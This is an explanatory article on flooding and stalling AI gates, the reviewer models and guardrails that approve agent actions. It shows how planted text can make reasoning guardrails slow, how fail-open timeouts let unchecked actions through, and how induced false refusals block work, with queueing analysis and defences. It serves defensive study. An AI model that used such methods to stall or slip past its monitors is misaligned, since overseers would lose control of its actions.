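# Flooding AI reviewers and gates: denial of service, stalls and defences

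## What is an AI gate, and how can it be flooded?

An AI gate is an automated component that must approve a request or an action before it can proceed. Companies put gates in front of chatbots, behind them, and between AI agents and the computers those agents operate. Many of the newer gates are AI models. A gate needs time and computing power to make each decision, and an attacker who uses these up can stop everything that is waiting for approval, even if no forbidden request gets through. This is called denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable to its legitimate users.

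Coding agents are one example. These are programs in which a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots) writes, edits and runs software for a user. Suppose an agent repairing a bug needs a missing library and proposes a shell command, a line of text for the operating system to execute, to download it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes what happens next in the company's agent, Codex, when automatic review is on. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and the download would cross its boundary, so Codex sends an approval request to a second agent, the reviewer. The command waits while the reviewer decides whether it should run and returns its reasons. If the reviewer approves, the command runs. If it refuses, Codex has to find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user.

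People used to do this job, and many still do. OpenAI justifies the move to AI reviewers on the grounds that a team of agents cannot stop every few minutes for someone to authorise a trivial web request. Anthropic has a second model review actions in the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that most paying customers would soon start in that mode. Gates of this kind now check actions in a good deal of everyday programming.

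A gate's verdict is its decision to allow or block an item. Verdicts take time even when nobody is attacking. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured about 9.2 seconds per action for the safety check in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They put a typical repair task at 15 to 30 actions, so even a 15-action task involves about 138 seconds of checking. A stall occurs when requests wait because the gate returns no verdicts or returns them too late. The system's designers choose beforehand what happens to a waiting item. A fail-open system lets the item through if the gate gives no verdict, while a fail-closed system blocks it, as Claude Code does if its server-side check times out.

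### Kinds of gate

A guardrail is a gate that checks the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI model against a safety policy. Zhou and colleagues sort guardrails into rules, classifiers and reasoning models. These categories matter for flooding because they differ widely in how much work a verdict takes and who controls that amount.

Rules usually need the least computation. A programmer writes conditions on things software can look up directly, such as keywords, tool names or permissions, and the gate checks each request against them. Claude Code's users can write rules that allow a tool, forbid it or require a question first, and a rule that forbids a tool applies in every mode. Rules are fast and predictable, but they ignore context, and deleting a folder may be necessary in one task and disastrous in another. A carelessly written regular expression, which is a pattern for matching text,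 can also take an enormous time to process a string designed to slow it down. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow AI systems down, treats this older attack as one of the closest relatives of the newer attacks on neural networks.

A classifier is a trained model that reads the item and outputs only a score or a single token. (A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, roughly a short word or a piece of one.) Software compares the score with a threshold to get the verdict. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example. Because the output hardly varies in size, the computation needed for a verdict depends mostly on the length of the input, which an operator can cap. However, a classifier trained on a fixed list of harms tends to miss new kinds of attack and attacks whose steps each look innocent.

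Developers turned to guardrails that write out their reasoning to close that gap. Such a guardrail is an LLM that reads the whole situation, including the user's task, the pages or files the agent has fetched and the action it now proposes, then writes an analysis and a verdict. Zhou and colleagues write this response as r = (φ, v), where φ is the analysis and v the verdict. Almost all the output is φ. The LLM generates one token at a time until it produces an end token, so nobody knows the length of φ in advance, and the text under review can influence it. An operator can set a maximum length, but a gate that reaches it before writing v returns no verdict.

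Product names don't reliably show which kind of gate a product uses. The "classifier" in Claude Code is by default Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose LLM, and the name alone doesn't show how much text it writes per verdict. OpenHands has no separate gate model. The agent's own LLM must rate the risk of each tool call it makes as low, medium or high. Operators also combine kinds of gate, using rules to decide the clear cases and sending the rest to a model. This is a form of triage, which uses checks that need little compute to limit how many items reach checks that need more.

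### Where gates sit

Some gates check user prompts before they reach the main model, and others check the model's answers before they reach the user. In both cases, the number of checks is roughly proportional to the number of messages, and a person can type only a limited number of those.

Gates on agent actions have far more to check, because one instruction from a user may set off dozens of actions. Some systems also check each action more than once. Zhou and colleagues tested a desktop agent that put every action through three checks. When several agents work together, a gate may also inspect the messages they send each other. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to LLM applications, did this in another of Zhou and colleagues' tests, and Claude Code's classifier reviews both commands and messages between agents.

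The remaining position for an AI gate is in front of submitted work. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* describes an AI reviewer that reads a pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code) and comments on serious problems. A reviewer like this only advises, but it becomes a gate once a project refuses to merge any change it has not passed. Software that screens bug reports or applications before a person sees them can become a gate in the same way.

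A gate's position also determines whose text it reads. A prompt gate mainly reads what the user typed, while an action gate reads web pages, code comments and emails by people neither the user nor the operator has dealt with.

### Why attackers would aim at the gate

An attacker could also target the agent's own model, an obvious choice, but Zhou and colleagues give reasons to target the gate. The first is that the gate runs on every action and the agent cannot safely continue without it, so a delay there repeats at each step of the task. The gate also has to read untrusted text. Its job is to examine suspicious material, so an operator can't close it off to strangers as they could a payroll database.

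Guardrails are expensive to run, and one guardrail service often handles traffic from many agents or customers. Gu and colleagues list guardrails among the shared resources whose use burdens other users as well as the sender. If items wait in one queue, a slow item delays everything behind it, which is called head-of-line blocking. An attacker who reaches one agent may therefore slow down others that never read the hostile text.

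Accuracy does not protect a gate from flooding. Gu and colleagues distinguish attacks on integrity, which change a model's answer, from attacks on availability, which make the answer late or costly but may leave it unchanged. Zhou and colleagues count their attack as successful if the guardrail uses excessive computation, even when it correctly blocks in the end. An operator who watched only the gate's error rate could miss such an attack.

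### Three routes to denial of service

Flooding means sending a gate more work than it can do in time. An attacker can do this with many items or with a few that each take a lot of work to process. An attacker can also deny service without flooding, by getting the gate to refuse legitimate requests.

An attacker can flood a gate with many ordinary items. This takes no skill with language models, but it does take accounts, machines or stolen credentials. The attacker needs more of these if the operator sets a rate limit, a cap on how much work one sender may submit in a given time.

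Flooding a gate with a few items that take a lot of work to check requires knowledge instead. Amplification is the work of checking a hostile item divided by the work of checking an ordinary one. At an amplification of 50, twenty hostile items load a gate as heavily as a thousand ordinary ones. Zhou and colleagues report figures between 13 and 63 across eight models. They assume an attacker who can run an open-source guardrail privately to find out what makes it slow, and who can put text where an agent may come across it, on a web page, in a public code repository or in a message. The attacker does not know the target's model, its instructions or the user's task, and sees only delays, timeouts and whether the action eventually goes through. The attacker also cannot make an agent visit the page, and so has little control over when the attack happens.

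An attacker can induce refusals by planting text that leads the gate to misjudge other people's legitimate requests, even when the gate is idle and quick. The attacker needs a place to plant text in the material that the gate reads alongside those requests, and some idea of what the gate treats as dangerous. Zhou and colleagues found this effect while trying to slow OpenHands down. Its safety check rated no action as high-risk without planted text, but gave false high and medium ratings when text was planted in a configuration file or in the README, a project's introductory file. They infer from these ratings that legitimate development work would be blocked. Because the experiment had a different aim, this is weaker evidence than their measurements of delay.

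### How security catalogues classify these attacks

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. Its 2023 list for LLM applications had an entry named Model Denial of Service. Sauter recounts in *Beyond DoS* that the 2025 edition replaced it with Unbounded Consumption, which is much broader. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* applies to any application that permits "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where an inference is one run of a model. It covers floods of inputs, queries chosen to use a lot of computation, and "denial of wallet", in which the attacker runs up the victim's cloud bill. It also covers copying a model through repeated queries, which need not make anything unavailable.

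The current edition of the OWASP LLM Top 10 is dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), Unbounded Consumption has risen from tenth place to sixth and now centres on cost asymmetry, where an attacker spends next to nothing to make the victim compute a great deal. Invicti, a security vendor, lists reasoning models among the things that multiply the cost of a single crafted input. The ranking mostly reflects opinion, since practitioners' votes carry three quarters of the weight and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents carries the rest.

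The other main catalogue is MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, describes techniques one by one and labels each with the strength of the evidence for it. "Feasible", as MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines it, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" is a step up, and "Realized" is the strongest label. In release 2026.07, these entries bear on flooding:

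| ATLAS entry | What the attacker does | Route | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of AI Service | Sends a flood of requests, or inputs that demand heavy, useless computation | Many items or costly items | Demonstrated |
| Excessive Queries | Sends a great number of normal or simple queries | Many items | Feasible |
| Resource-Intensive Queries | Crafts inputs that take unusual amounts of computation | Costly items | Feasible |
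| Agentic Resource Consumption | Plants instructions that set an agent making needless tool calls or delegating to itself in a loop | Many items, which the victim's own agent produces | Feasible |
| Spamming AI System with Chaff Data | Sends junk that sets off detections, or actions that need a person's approval | Many items, which end up with human reviewers | Feasible |

The three middle entries belong to the technique MITRE calls Cost Harvesting. Its main aim is financial harm, but MITRE also lists saturated queues and lost service among the results. MITRE adds that a few resource-intensive queries may be harder to detect and limit than a plain flood. Agentic Resource Consumption matters to anyone who runs an action gate because each needless tool call is one more action to check. An attacker can therefore create many checks with a single well-placed text, without owning any accounts.

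None of the five entries is labelled "Realized", and none is specifically about gates, although chaff data comes close because it uses up reviewers' attention. Induced refusals don't fit the table well, because a gate that wrongly blocks legitimate work may be running at its normal speed and cost.

### Terms for load and failure

Utilisation, written ρ (rho), is the share of a gate's capacity in use. A gate that can check 100 ordinary items a minute and receives 80 runs at ρ = 0.8. Goodput is the rate at which legitimate requests are completed in time to be useful, and it can collapse while the gate is working at full capacity. If a gate returns 100 verdicts a minute, of which 70 concern hostile junk and 10 reach users who have already given up, its goodput is at most 20 a minute.

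When a gate has too much to do, its operator can deliberately refuse some work so that the rest gets done in time, which engineers call load shedding. The operator can also escalate an item, which means passing it from one checker to a slower or more careful one, often a person.

Computer scientists distinguish between safety and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a forbidden command running. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every legitimate command running. A fail-closed gate that has stalled permanently still meets that safety property, because nothing it guards runs, but it violates the liveness property once a legitimate command is waiting.

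## Is a system that has stalled still safe?

A stalled fail-closed gate is still safe in the technical sense, which covers only the actions the gate exists to stop. That sense excludes whatever the gate's users are waiting for, some of which may matter to safety in the everyday sense.

### Safety and liveness

The distinction between safety (what must not happen) and liveness (what must happen) comes from Lamport (1977), *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. The paper dealt with programs made of several processes running at once, whose steps can interleave in too many ways to test them all. In one example, a producer puts messages into a buffer of limited size and a consumer takes them out. The safety property is that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one. Lamport's proof allows for runs in which only one of the two processes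 ever gets a turn. Such runs must be excluded to prove a liveness property, but they don't violate the safety property, because a consumer that never runs takes nothing from an empty buffer.

Alpern and Schneider (1985) formally defined safety and liveness in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (if a program stops, its last state repeats forever) and a property as a set of executions. Let P be a property, σ an execution, and σᵢ the first i states of σ.

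- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is some i such that no continuation of σᵢ lies in P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite partial execution has at least one continuation that lies in P.

A safety violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be repaired afterwards, but a system that has not yet met a liveness requirement can always meet it later.

By these definitions, "no unapproved action runs" is a safety property, because a later approval cannot undo the breach once an unapproved command has started. "Every legitimate request is eventually decided" is a liveness property, because the gate may still decide a request however long it has waited.

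This makes a stall awkward to diagnose. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç note in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* that watching a finite part of an execution can always reveal a violation of a safety property, but never of a liveness property. So if a gate has been silent for an hour, its operator can't prove from the logs that it will stay silent.

"Decided" is also a weak requirement, since a gate that instantly blocks every request satisfies both properties. Users want their legitimate requests allowed. If a block is final, the gate must never block a legitimate request (safety) and must eventually decide every one (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split into a safety property and a liveness property that must both hold. Flooding attacks the liveness part, while planted text that makes a gate refuse legitimate requests attacks the safety part.

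Some stalls do break a safety property. Alpern and Schneider class freedom from deadlock as a safety property, where deadlock means that processes are waiting for one another and none can proceed. If a gate is waiting for a service that is waiting for the gate's approval, that property has already been violated, and the violation can't be undone. An overloaded gate hasn't violated it, because the gate could still catch up.

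### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Fred Schneider later asked, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which policies a mechanism can enforce if it watches a system run and stops it just before a violation. He includes firewalls and most operating system protection among these mechanisms. The monitor sees only the current execution, so the policy has to judge each execution by itself. The monitor can't see the future either, so it has to stop an execution that is unacceptable so far, even if later steps would have put things right. It must also reject any unacceptable execution within a finite time. A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt a system cannot enforce a liveness property, apart from the trivial one that permits everything.

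Schneider gives the example of a seller who has been paid. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may stop acting.

AI gates usually refuse one action and leave the agent running, as the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex does. Schneider considered this variant, in which the monitor notifies the system and the system tries another step. He concluded that adding it to halting would not enlarge the set of enforceable policies, so the result should apply to these gates too. Other researchers have studied monitors that can insert actions, and some of these can enforce more than safety. Inserting actions does little to help a flooded gate, though, because the gate is short of computing time to reach its verdicts.

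A monitor that enforces a stricter policy than the intended one also enforces the intended one, because forbidding more executions can never break a safety property. Schneider points to the extreme case, a policy that permits no execution at all. A stalled fail-closed gate comes close to enforcing that policy, so it would pass a test that checks only for forbidden actions, just as a perfect gate would.

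A second requirement is needed to tell them apart. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) refined Schneider's account and gave conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for a policy to be enforceable. In the conference version, Basin and colleagues require an enforcement mechanism to be sound, meaning it prevents every execution that breaks the policy, and transparent, meaning it never stops an execution that complies. A stalled fail-closed gate is sound but not transparent. Basin and colleagues also require every check to finish but set no limit on how long it may take, so an attacker can make a gate reason for ten minutes instead of ten seconds without breaking any of the theory's assumptions.

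### Why a gate cannot enforce its own deadline

Few people waiting for a gate would accept a guarantee only that a verdict will come eventually. Suppose the gate must instead return a verdict within 10 seconds of a request. If it hasn't done so after 10 seconds, it has violated the requirement, and a later verdict can't undo the violation. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, the deadline has turned a liveness property into a safety property. Henzinger's *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (1992) explains this shift by the fact that time advances whatever the system does.

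Halting monitors can't enforce a deadline measured in seconds, even though it is a safety property, as Schneider had already pointed out. Halting works only if it prevents the event that would complete the breach, and here that event is the passing of a second, which a monitor can't prevent. Schneider adds that the policy becomes enforceable if it counts execution steps instead of seconds, because the monitor can freeze the system before the last permitted step, but the request is then still waiting. A stall satisfies a deadline measured in steps, so such a deadline is of little use to the person who made the request.

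Basin and colleagues built this difference into the theory. They divide events into those a monitor can control, by stopping the system before they occur, and those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They then compare two policies:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least 3 time units.
- Every request must be followed by a delivery within 3 time units.

Both are safety properties in the ordinary sense. The first is enforceable, because the monitor controls logins and can hold them back until it has counted enough ticks. No monitor can enforce the second. A request followed by three ticks still complies, since the delivery may come before the fourth, so the monitor has to accept it. If the next event is a fourth tick, the policy is broken, and the monitor cannot prevent that tick. In the refined theory, a policy is enforceable only if every violation can be traced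 to an event the monitor controls.

Because a gate controls whether actions run, it can guarantee that no action runs without a verdict or on a verdict that came too late. This control doesn't let it guarantee that the verdict comes on time. A timer can supply a default answer when the deadline passes, but that answer isn't based on a completed check, and designers have to decide separately whether it should be "allow" or "block".

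Whether a stalled system is safe also depends on its state when it stalls, because some safety properties involve deadlines. Suppose an agent has taken a hospital's booking site offline for an update and proposes the command that would bring it back. If the gate stalls, no unapproved command runs, but the site stays down. "The site is never down for more than an hour" is a safety property too, and a stall of more than an hour violates it.

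### Denial of service as a broken waiting time

Virgil Gligor's *A Note on the Denial-of-Service Problem* (1983) gave an early general definition of denial of service for operating systems and traced every case to dependencies between users. Yu and Gligor's *A Formal Specification and Verification Method for the Prevention of Denial of Service* (1988) states the definition in full, which is that one group of authorised users denies a service to another by making it unavailable to them for longer than the intended and advertised waiting time.

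Under this definition, whether service has been denied depends on what the system guaranteed. Real-time systems usually guaranteed a maximum waiting time, which is a deadline like the one above. Most shared computers of the period guaranteed only that every user would be served in some finite time, which is a liveness property, and they usually left this guarantee implicit. Yu and Gligor note that a system can always detect when a maximum waiting time is exceeded, because it can start a timer with each request, though they don't suggest that a timer prevents the delay.

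They also warn against defining denial of service by crashes. A crash need not deny anyone service if another machine takes over in time, and users can lose service without a crash while people outside the affected group may notice nothing. An operator who checks only whether the gate is running could miss that one team's requests have been waiting all morning.

Yu and Gligor's main claim is that a service can't, in general, guarantee even a finite waiting time by its own design. A user may take a large share of some resource and never give it back, and this can't be predicted from the service's internal rules. Their guarantee has three components: a fairness policy, which ensures that a user who keeps getting chances to proceed isn't passed over forever; a simultaneity policy, which ensures that those chances arise; and user agreements, which are rules that all users must keep about which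 requests they make and in what order. In the journal version, *A specification and verification method for preventing denial of service*, Yu and Gligor (1990) argue that without stated user agreements nobody can show that denial of service is prevented, even where access is provably fair.

Users need not be trusted to keep the agreements, because Yu and Gligor allow for code that checks or reorders calls before they reach the service. The thesis *Performance Analysis of an Application-Level Mechanism for Preventing Service Flooding* simulates a later scheme by Gligor in which dedicated servers generate and enforce such agreements for public internet services.

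The harder problem for an AI gate is that the attacker may not be a user. Meadows raised a similar objection about computer networks in *A Formal Framework and Evaluation Method for Network Denial of Service*. Attackers tie up a server while it is still exchanging messages to establish who they are, before any access policy can apply to them. Such a policy is even harder to apply to someone who plants text on a web page for agents to find, because the gate receives that text from a legitimate user's agent and the person who wrote it has not agreed to any rules.

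*A resource allocation model for denial of service* (Millen, 1992) describes waiting-time policies, which are a more modest kind of promise because they protect only benign processes and may be probabilistic. An operator could promise, for instance, that 99% of legitimate requests get a verdict within ten seconds. The operator can keep that promise despite an occasional slow check, but only if the gate has enough capacity for the work it accepts.

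### What a gate must give up under overload

When items arrive faster than a gate can check them, some will not have a completed check. Suppose a gate can check 50 items a second and 80 arrive. Over t seconds, starting with an empty queue, 80t items arrive and the gate completes at most 50t checks, so at least 30t items, or 37.5%, have no completed check. Each of these has been refused unchecked or let through unchecked, or is still waiting. In general, if λ items arrive per second and the gate can check μ, with λ greater than μ, the share without a completed check is at least 1 − μ/λ. Making the gate more accurate doesn't lower this minimum, because it doesn't depend on the verdicts.

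Now suppose the operator makes three promises: the gate admits every item, it checks each one fully before letting it run, and it returns each verdict within T seconds. At time t, the gate must have finished every item that arrived at least T seconds earlier, which makes 80(t − T) items. It can have finished no more than 50t. The promises can therefore hold together only while

80(t − T) ≤ 50t, or t ≤ 8T/3.

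With a ten-second deadline, at least one promise fails within about 27 seconds of the overload starting, whatever order the gate takes the items in. Waiting can absorb a shorter burst, but not a lasting overload.

If the operator gives up complete checking, unapproved actions run and the system is no longer safe. Giving up the deadline instead preserves safety, but the queue grows by 30 items a second. Liveness also holds if the queue has unlimited room and the gate takes items in order of arrival, because an item that arrives t seconds into the overload waits 0.6t seconds, which is always finite. After a day of overload, a new request waits more than 14 hours, so although the gate eventually decides every item, its goodput is practically zero.

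The operator can instead refuse some items on arrival, which is called load shedding. This preserves the safety property and can still meet the deadline for the items admitted. Users whose items are refused are not served, but they find out at once and can try again later or go elsewhere.

Reducing the computation each check needs raises the 50, and an attacker can lower it by sending items that take more computation to check. Zhou and colleagues found that the obvious defence, a hard limit on how many tokens the gate may write about each item, only replaces one failure with another. Checks are bypassed in a fail-open system, and service is denied in a fail-closed one. The limit bounds the computation spent on each item, but an item whose check was cut short still belongs to the unchecked share.

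The count determines the size of that share, but not which items are in it. Suppose 40 of the 80 items arriving each second are legitimate. If the gate picks 50 at random to check, it checks about 25 legitimate ones and leaves about 15 unserved. An operator who could identify the legitimate items before the full check could serve all 40, since the gate can check 50.

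## How much traffic does it take to stall a gate?

A gate that can check 50 items a second falls behind when 80 arrive each second. Much less traffic can make it too slow to be useful, even while it has spare capacity. The amount depends on how busy the gate already is and how much its checks vary in length. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, covers both effects. For a gate of ordinary speed and load, about two dozen slow-to-check items a minute can cause as much delay as 1,200 ordinary ones.

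### The gate as a queue

The simplest model is a gate that checks one item at a time, in order of arrival. Items arrive at random moments, independently of one another, at an average rate of λ (lambda) per second. The service time S is the time the gate needs to check an item. It varies from item to item, and E[S] is its average. A gate that is never idle can therefore check μ = 1/E[S] items a second. Each second brings λ items with an average of E[S] seconds of work apiece, so the utilisation is

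ρ = λE[S] = λ/μ.

While ρ, the seconds of work that arrive each second, is below 1, the queue keeps returning to zero. Above 1, the queue grows without limit.

The simplest formula for delay applies when service times follow an exponential distribution, in which most checks are short and a few are much longer. The mean time an item spends at the gate, including its own check, is then

1/(μ − λ).

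If a gate can process 50 items a second (μ = 50), the average item takes 50 milliseconds (ms) when 30 items arrive each second, 200 ms at 45 and one second at 49. Going from 45 to 49 increases traffic by less than a tenth but makes the average item take five times as long. Legitimate users already use most of the capacity at that point, so an attacker only has to add the last few items a second.

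The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s, works for any distribution of service times. The mean wait before an item's own check begins is

W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ)).

E[S²], the second moment, is the average of the squared service times. A short derivation shows where the square comes from. An arriving item waits for the check in progress to finish and then for the items already in the queue. On average λW items are waiting, and each takes E[S] seconds, so the queue adds λW × E[S] = ρW seconds. If R is the average time left on the check in progress, then W = R + ρW, which gives W = R/(1 − ρ).

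R, the average time an arriving item waits for the check in progress to finish, depends on the square of each check's length. A check that lasts S seconds delays the items that arrive during it, and each waits an average of S/2 seconds for it to finish. The gate starts λ checks a second, so R = λE[S²]/2. A check 50 times as long as usual delays 50 times as many arrivals, each for 50 times as long on average, so it adds 2,500 times as much to R while using 50 times the capacity.

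### Costly items compared with sheer volume

A gate that needs exactly 20 ms per item and receives 30 items a second has a utilisation of 30 × 0.02 = 0.6. Since E[S²] is 0.0004, the mean wait is 30 × 0.0004 / (2 × 0.4) = 0.015 seconds, or 15 ms.

If 1% of those items take 1 second each, an amplification of 50, the average service time rises only from 20 ms to 29.8 ms, and ρ rises to 0.894. But E[S²] rises to 0.0104, 26 times its earlier value, so the mean wait becomes 30 × 0.0104 / (2 × 0.106), or about 1.5 seconds. That wait is roughly a hundred times the original, and it takes only one slow item every 3.3 seconds to cause it. The gate saturates when the share p of slow items reaches about 1.36%, the solution to 30 × (0.02 + 0.98p) = 1.

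An attacker who relies on volume sends extra items that each take the usual 20 ms. The last column of this table shows how many of these items would produce the same mean wait.

| Share of items that take 1 second | Costly items a minute | ρ | Mean wait | Extra ordinary items a minute for the same wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.600 | 15 ms | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1.8 | 0.629 | 57 ms | 750 |
| 0.5% | 9 | 0.747 | 320 ms | 1,110 |
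| 1% | 18 | 0.894 | 1.5 s | 1,180 |
| 1.3% | 23.4 | 0.982 | 11 s | just under 1,200 |
| 1.36% | 24.5 | 1 | no limit | 1,200 |

At saturation, the volume attacker needs about 49 times as many items, which is close to the amplification of 50. The gap is much wider below saturation, where fewer than two slow items a minute cause as much delay as 750 ordinary ones. Amplification therefore understates how much a hostile item delays others when the gate has spare capacity. If the volume attacker only brought ρ to 0.894, the mean wait would be 84 ms instead of 1.5 seconds.

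Counting the backlog gives the same saturation point as the formula. While the gate spends 1 second on a slow item, about 30 others pile up behind it. The gate then clears 50 items a second while 30 more arrive, so it needs another 1.5 seconds to catch up. Each slow item therefore disrupts traffic for about 2.5 seconds. If one arrives every 2.5 seconds, or 24 a minute, the gate only just clears each backlog before the next one starts.

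### How realistic the example is

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that Uber runs on messages to and from its customer-facing agents. In tests on a single accelerator, a chip built for running neural networks, at 5 to 50 requests a second, the median time per call stayed between 19 and 25 ms, and 90% of calls finished within about 61 ms. The slowest 1% took more than 100 ms once the load reached 30 requests a second. These figures exclude delays in the network and the surrounding application.

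The accelerator's utilisation stayed below 65% throughout. A gate that checked one item at a time, taking 20 ms each, would be fully occupied at 50 requests a second, so the accelerator must have worked on several requests at once. This guardrail can therefore handle more ordinary traffic before slowing down than the one-at-a-time model predicts.

Persona Guardrail would also be a poor target for one-second items, unlike gates that write out their reasoning. It writes a single token per verdict, and about 93% of its input is fixed instructions whose processing it can reuse between requests. Pal and colleagues also cap the input at 4,096 tokens. The 2.1% of production prompts that exceed the cap are refused before they reach the accelerator, so they use almost none of its time.

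Larger operators run several checkers behind one queue. There is no exact general formula for the mean wait in that case, but k checkers still saturate when λE[S] reaches k. Ten checkers like the one in the example, already handling 300 legitimate items a second, would saturate if an attacker added 240 costly items a minute or 12,000 ordinary ones. A single long check does less harm than it would with one checker, because other items can go to a free checker. Ten costly items that arrive together would still occupy all ten checkers for a second.

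Timing matters because an attacker need not send items at random moments. Kingman's formula is an approximation for other arrival patterns and is most accurate near saturation:

W ≈ (ρ/(1 − ρ)) × ((cₐ² + cₛ²)/2) × E[S].

Here cₐ is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their mean, and cₛ is the same ratio for service times. For random arrivals, cₐ is 1. At ρ = 0.9 with constant 20 ms checks, the formula gives a mean wait of 90 ms. If bursts raise cₐ to 3, the mean wait rises to 810 ms, even if the total number of items stays the same.

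Gu and colleagues describe GateDrain, an attack that adds to the queue for a cloud model that handles images a smaller model is unsure about. Slightly altered images raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, without any additional requests. In a case study with random arrivals and a cloud service already near capacity, the 99th-percentile delay for legitimate users (the delay that only 1% of their requests exceed) rose more than tenfold. Across four arrival patterns, the increase ranged from 2.26 to 12.8 times, so the damage depended on the arrival pattern as well as the amount of work.

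How much a longer wait matters depends on how long the rest of the request takes. In Gu and colleagues' simple model of stages that run one after another, if a stage normally takes a share f of the total time and becomes A times slower, the whole request takes 1 + f(A − 1) times as long. In the worked example, waiting and checking together go from 35 ms to about 1.5 seconds, so A is roughly 43. If the gate normally accounts for 2% of a request's time, the request takes 1.84 times as long. A chatbot's user might tolerate that, but an agent that has to pass 30 such checks in turn would lose about 44 seconds.

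### What happens past saturation

Suppose a gate processes one item at a time and receives 30 legitimate items a second, each taking 20 milliseconds. An attacker then adds 30 items a minute that each take one second. The gate now receives 1.1 seconds of work every second, so its backlog grows by 0.1 seconds every second. After ten minutes, a new item waits one minute.

Callers rarely wait that long. If they give up after ten seconds, the first will do so less than two minutes into the attack. A gate that keeps checking items in order of arrival, including abandoned ones, will then finish every check too late, and its goodput will fall to zero.

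Mogul and Ramakrishnan (1997), in *Eliminating Receive Livelock in an Interrupt-Driven Kernel*, studied a version of this problem in operating systems, where network packets arrived faster than the computer could process them. Each arriving packet could trigger an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor stop its current task and attend to the network. At high rates, the processor spent all its time accepting packets and had none left to process them. A system that stays busy in this way but makes no useful progress is in receive livelock.

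One test involved a gate in the strict sense. A router passed each packet to a screening program of the kind that firewalls used to keep out unwanted traffic. The program was set to accept everything, so none of the losses were rejections. The router performed poorly above 2,000 packets a second and forwarded nothing at about 6,000. Receiving packets took priority over screening them, so the screening program's queue filled up and the program never ran to empty it. The router then discarded packets it had already spent a good deal of time processing.

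Mogul and Ramakrishnan first rewrote the way the system accepted packets, but the new version performed about as badly as the original when the screening program was running. They eliminated the livelock by making the system stop accepting packets whenever the screening queue was full. Peak throughput also rose, from under 2,000 packets a second to more than 2,900. Their rule was to drop work before the system has put any effort into it, and to finish what it has accepted.

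The rule fits an AI gate that reasons, because a timeout just before the verdict wastes the whole analysis, while refusing the item on arrival takes almost no computation. But the gate can end up refusing a very large number of items. Gu and colleagues describe AESOP, an attack on chains of models in which one model's output determines how much work the next receives. In a test with limited queues and other common safeguards, the operator had to either let throughput fall from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs a second or discard 96.7% of the data.

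### Why a gate may stay down after the attack

Receive livelock ends when the input drops far enough. The gate in the example would also recover if nobody resent anything. Once the hostile items stop, legitimate traffic brings only 0.6 seconds of work each second, so the gate clears a minute's worth of backlogged work in two and a half minutes.

However, most software resends requests that time out. Suppose every caller gives up after ten seconds and tries once more, while the gate keeps checking the abandoned copies. Once the backlog exceeds ten seconds, all 30 requests a second time out and are resent, so the gate receives 60 items a second. Checking those takes 1.2 seconds, so the backlog grows even without hostile items. If the operator empties the queue, new requests get verdicts in about 35 ms on average, hardly any are resent, and utilisation returns to 0.6. With the same legitimate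 users, the gate can therefore either keep up or fall further and further behind, and a short attack can move it from the first condition to the second.

Bronson and colleagues introduced the term metastable failure for outages of this sort in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). They drew on years of operating large distributed systems (services that run across many computers) and argued that failures which look quite different fit one framework. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes the states involved. A stable system becomes vulnerable when its load rises or its capacity falls. It still works normally until a trigger overloads it, and then a sustaining effect, such as retries, keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone.

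In the example, retries can sustain an overload only when mρ is greater than 1, where m is the maximum number of attempts per request and ρ is the utilisation from legitimate first attempts alone. With two attempts per request, a gate is vulnerable above a utilisation of 0.5, which an operator might well regard as comfortable. With four, it is vulnerable above 0.25. Agents may make this worse, because an agent whose command gets no verdict can propose a different command for the same purpose, and the gate has to check that one too.

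Metastable failures are well documented outside AI. Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports and found 21 of them. The outages most commonly lasted between 4 and 10 hours. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' mistakes, so an attacker is only one possible cause. Operators recovered by shedding load, restarting machines, adding capacity or changing settings.

A timeout and a retry are each sensible precautions, but their interaction causes trouble that is hard to spot by examining one component at a time. Bronson and colleagues considered it an open problem to find a systematic way to build systems that resist unknown metastable failures. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining queueing models with simulators and emulated services to predict the conditions that make a particular service vulnerable. An operator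 could apply the same approach to a gate before anyone attacks it.

### A measured attack on a model service

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the most striking measurements of a low-rate attack in *ThinkTrap*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They attacked model services that answer users' prompts. These services are not gates, but a guardrail that writes out its reasoning runs on the same kind of system.

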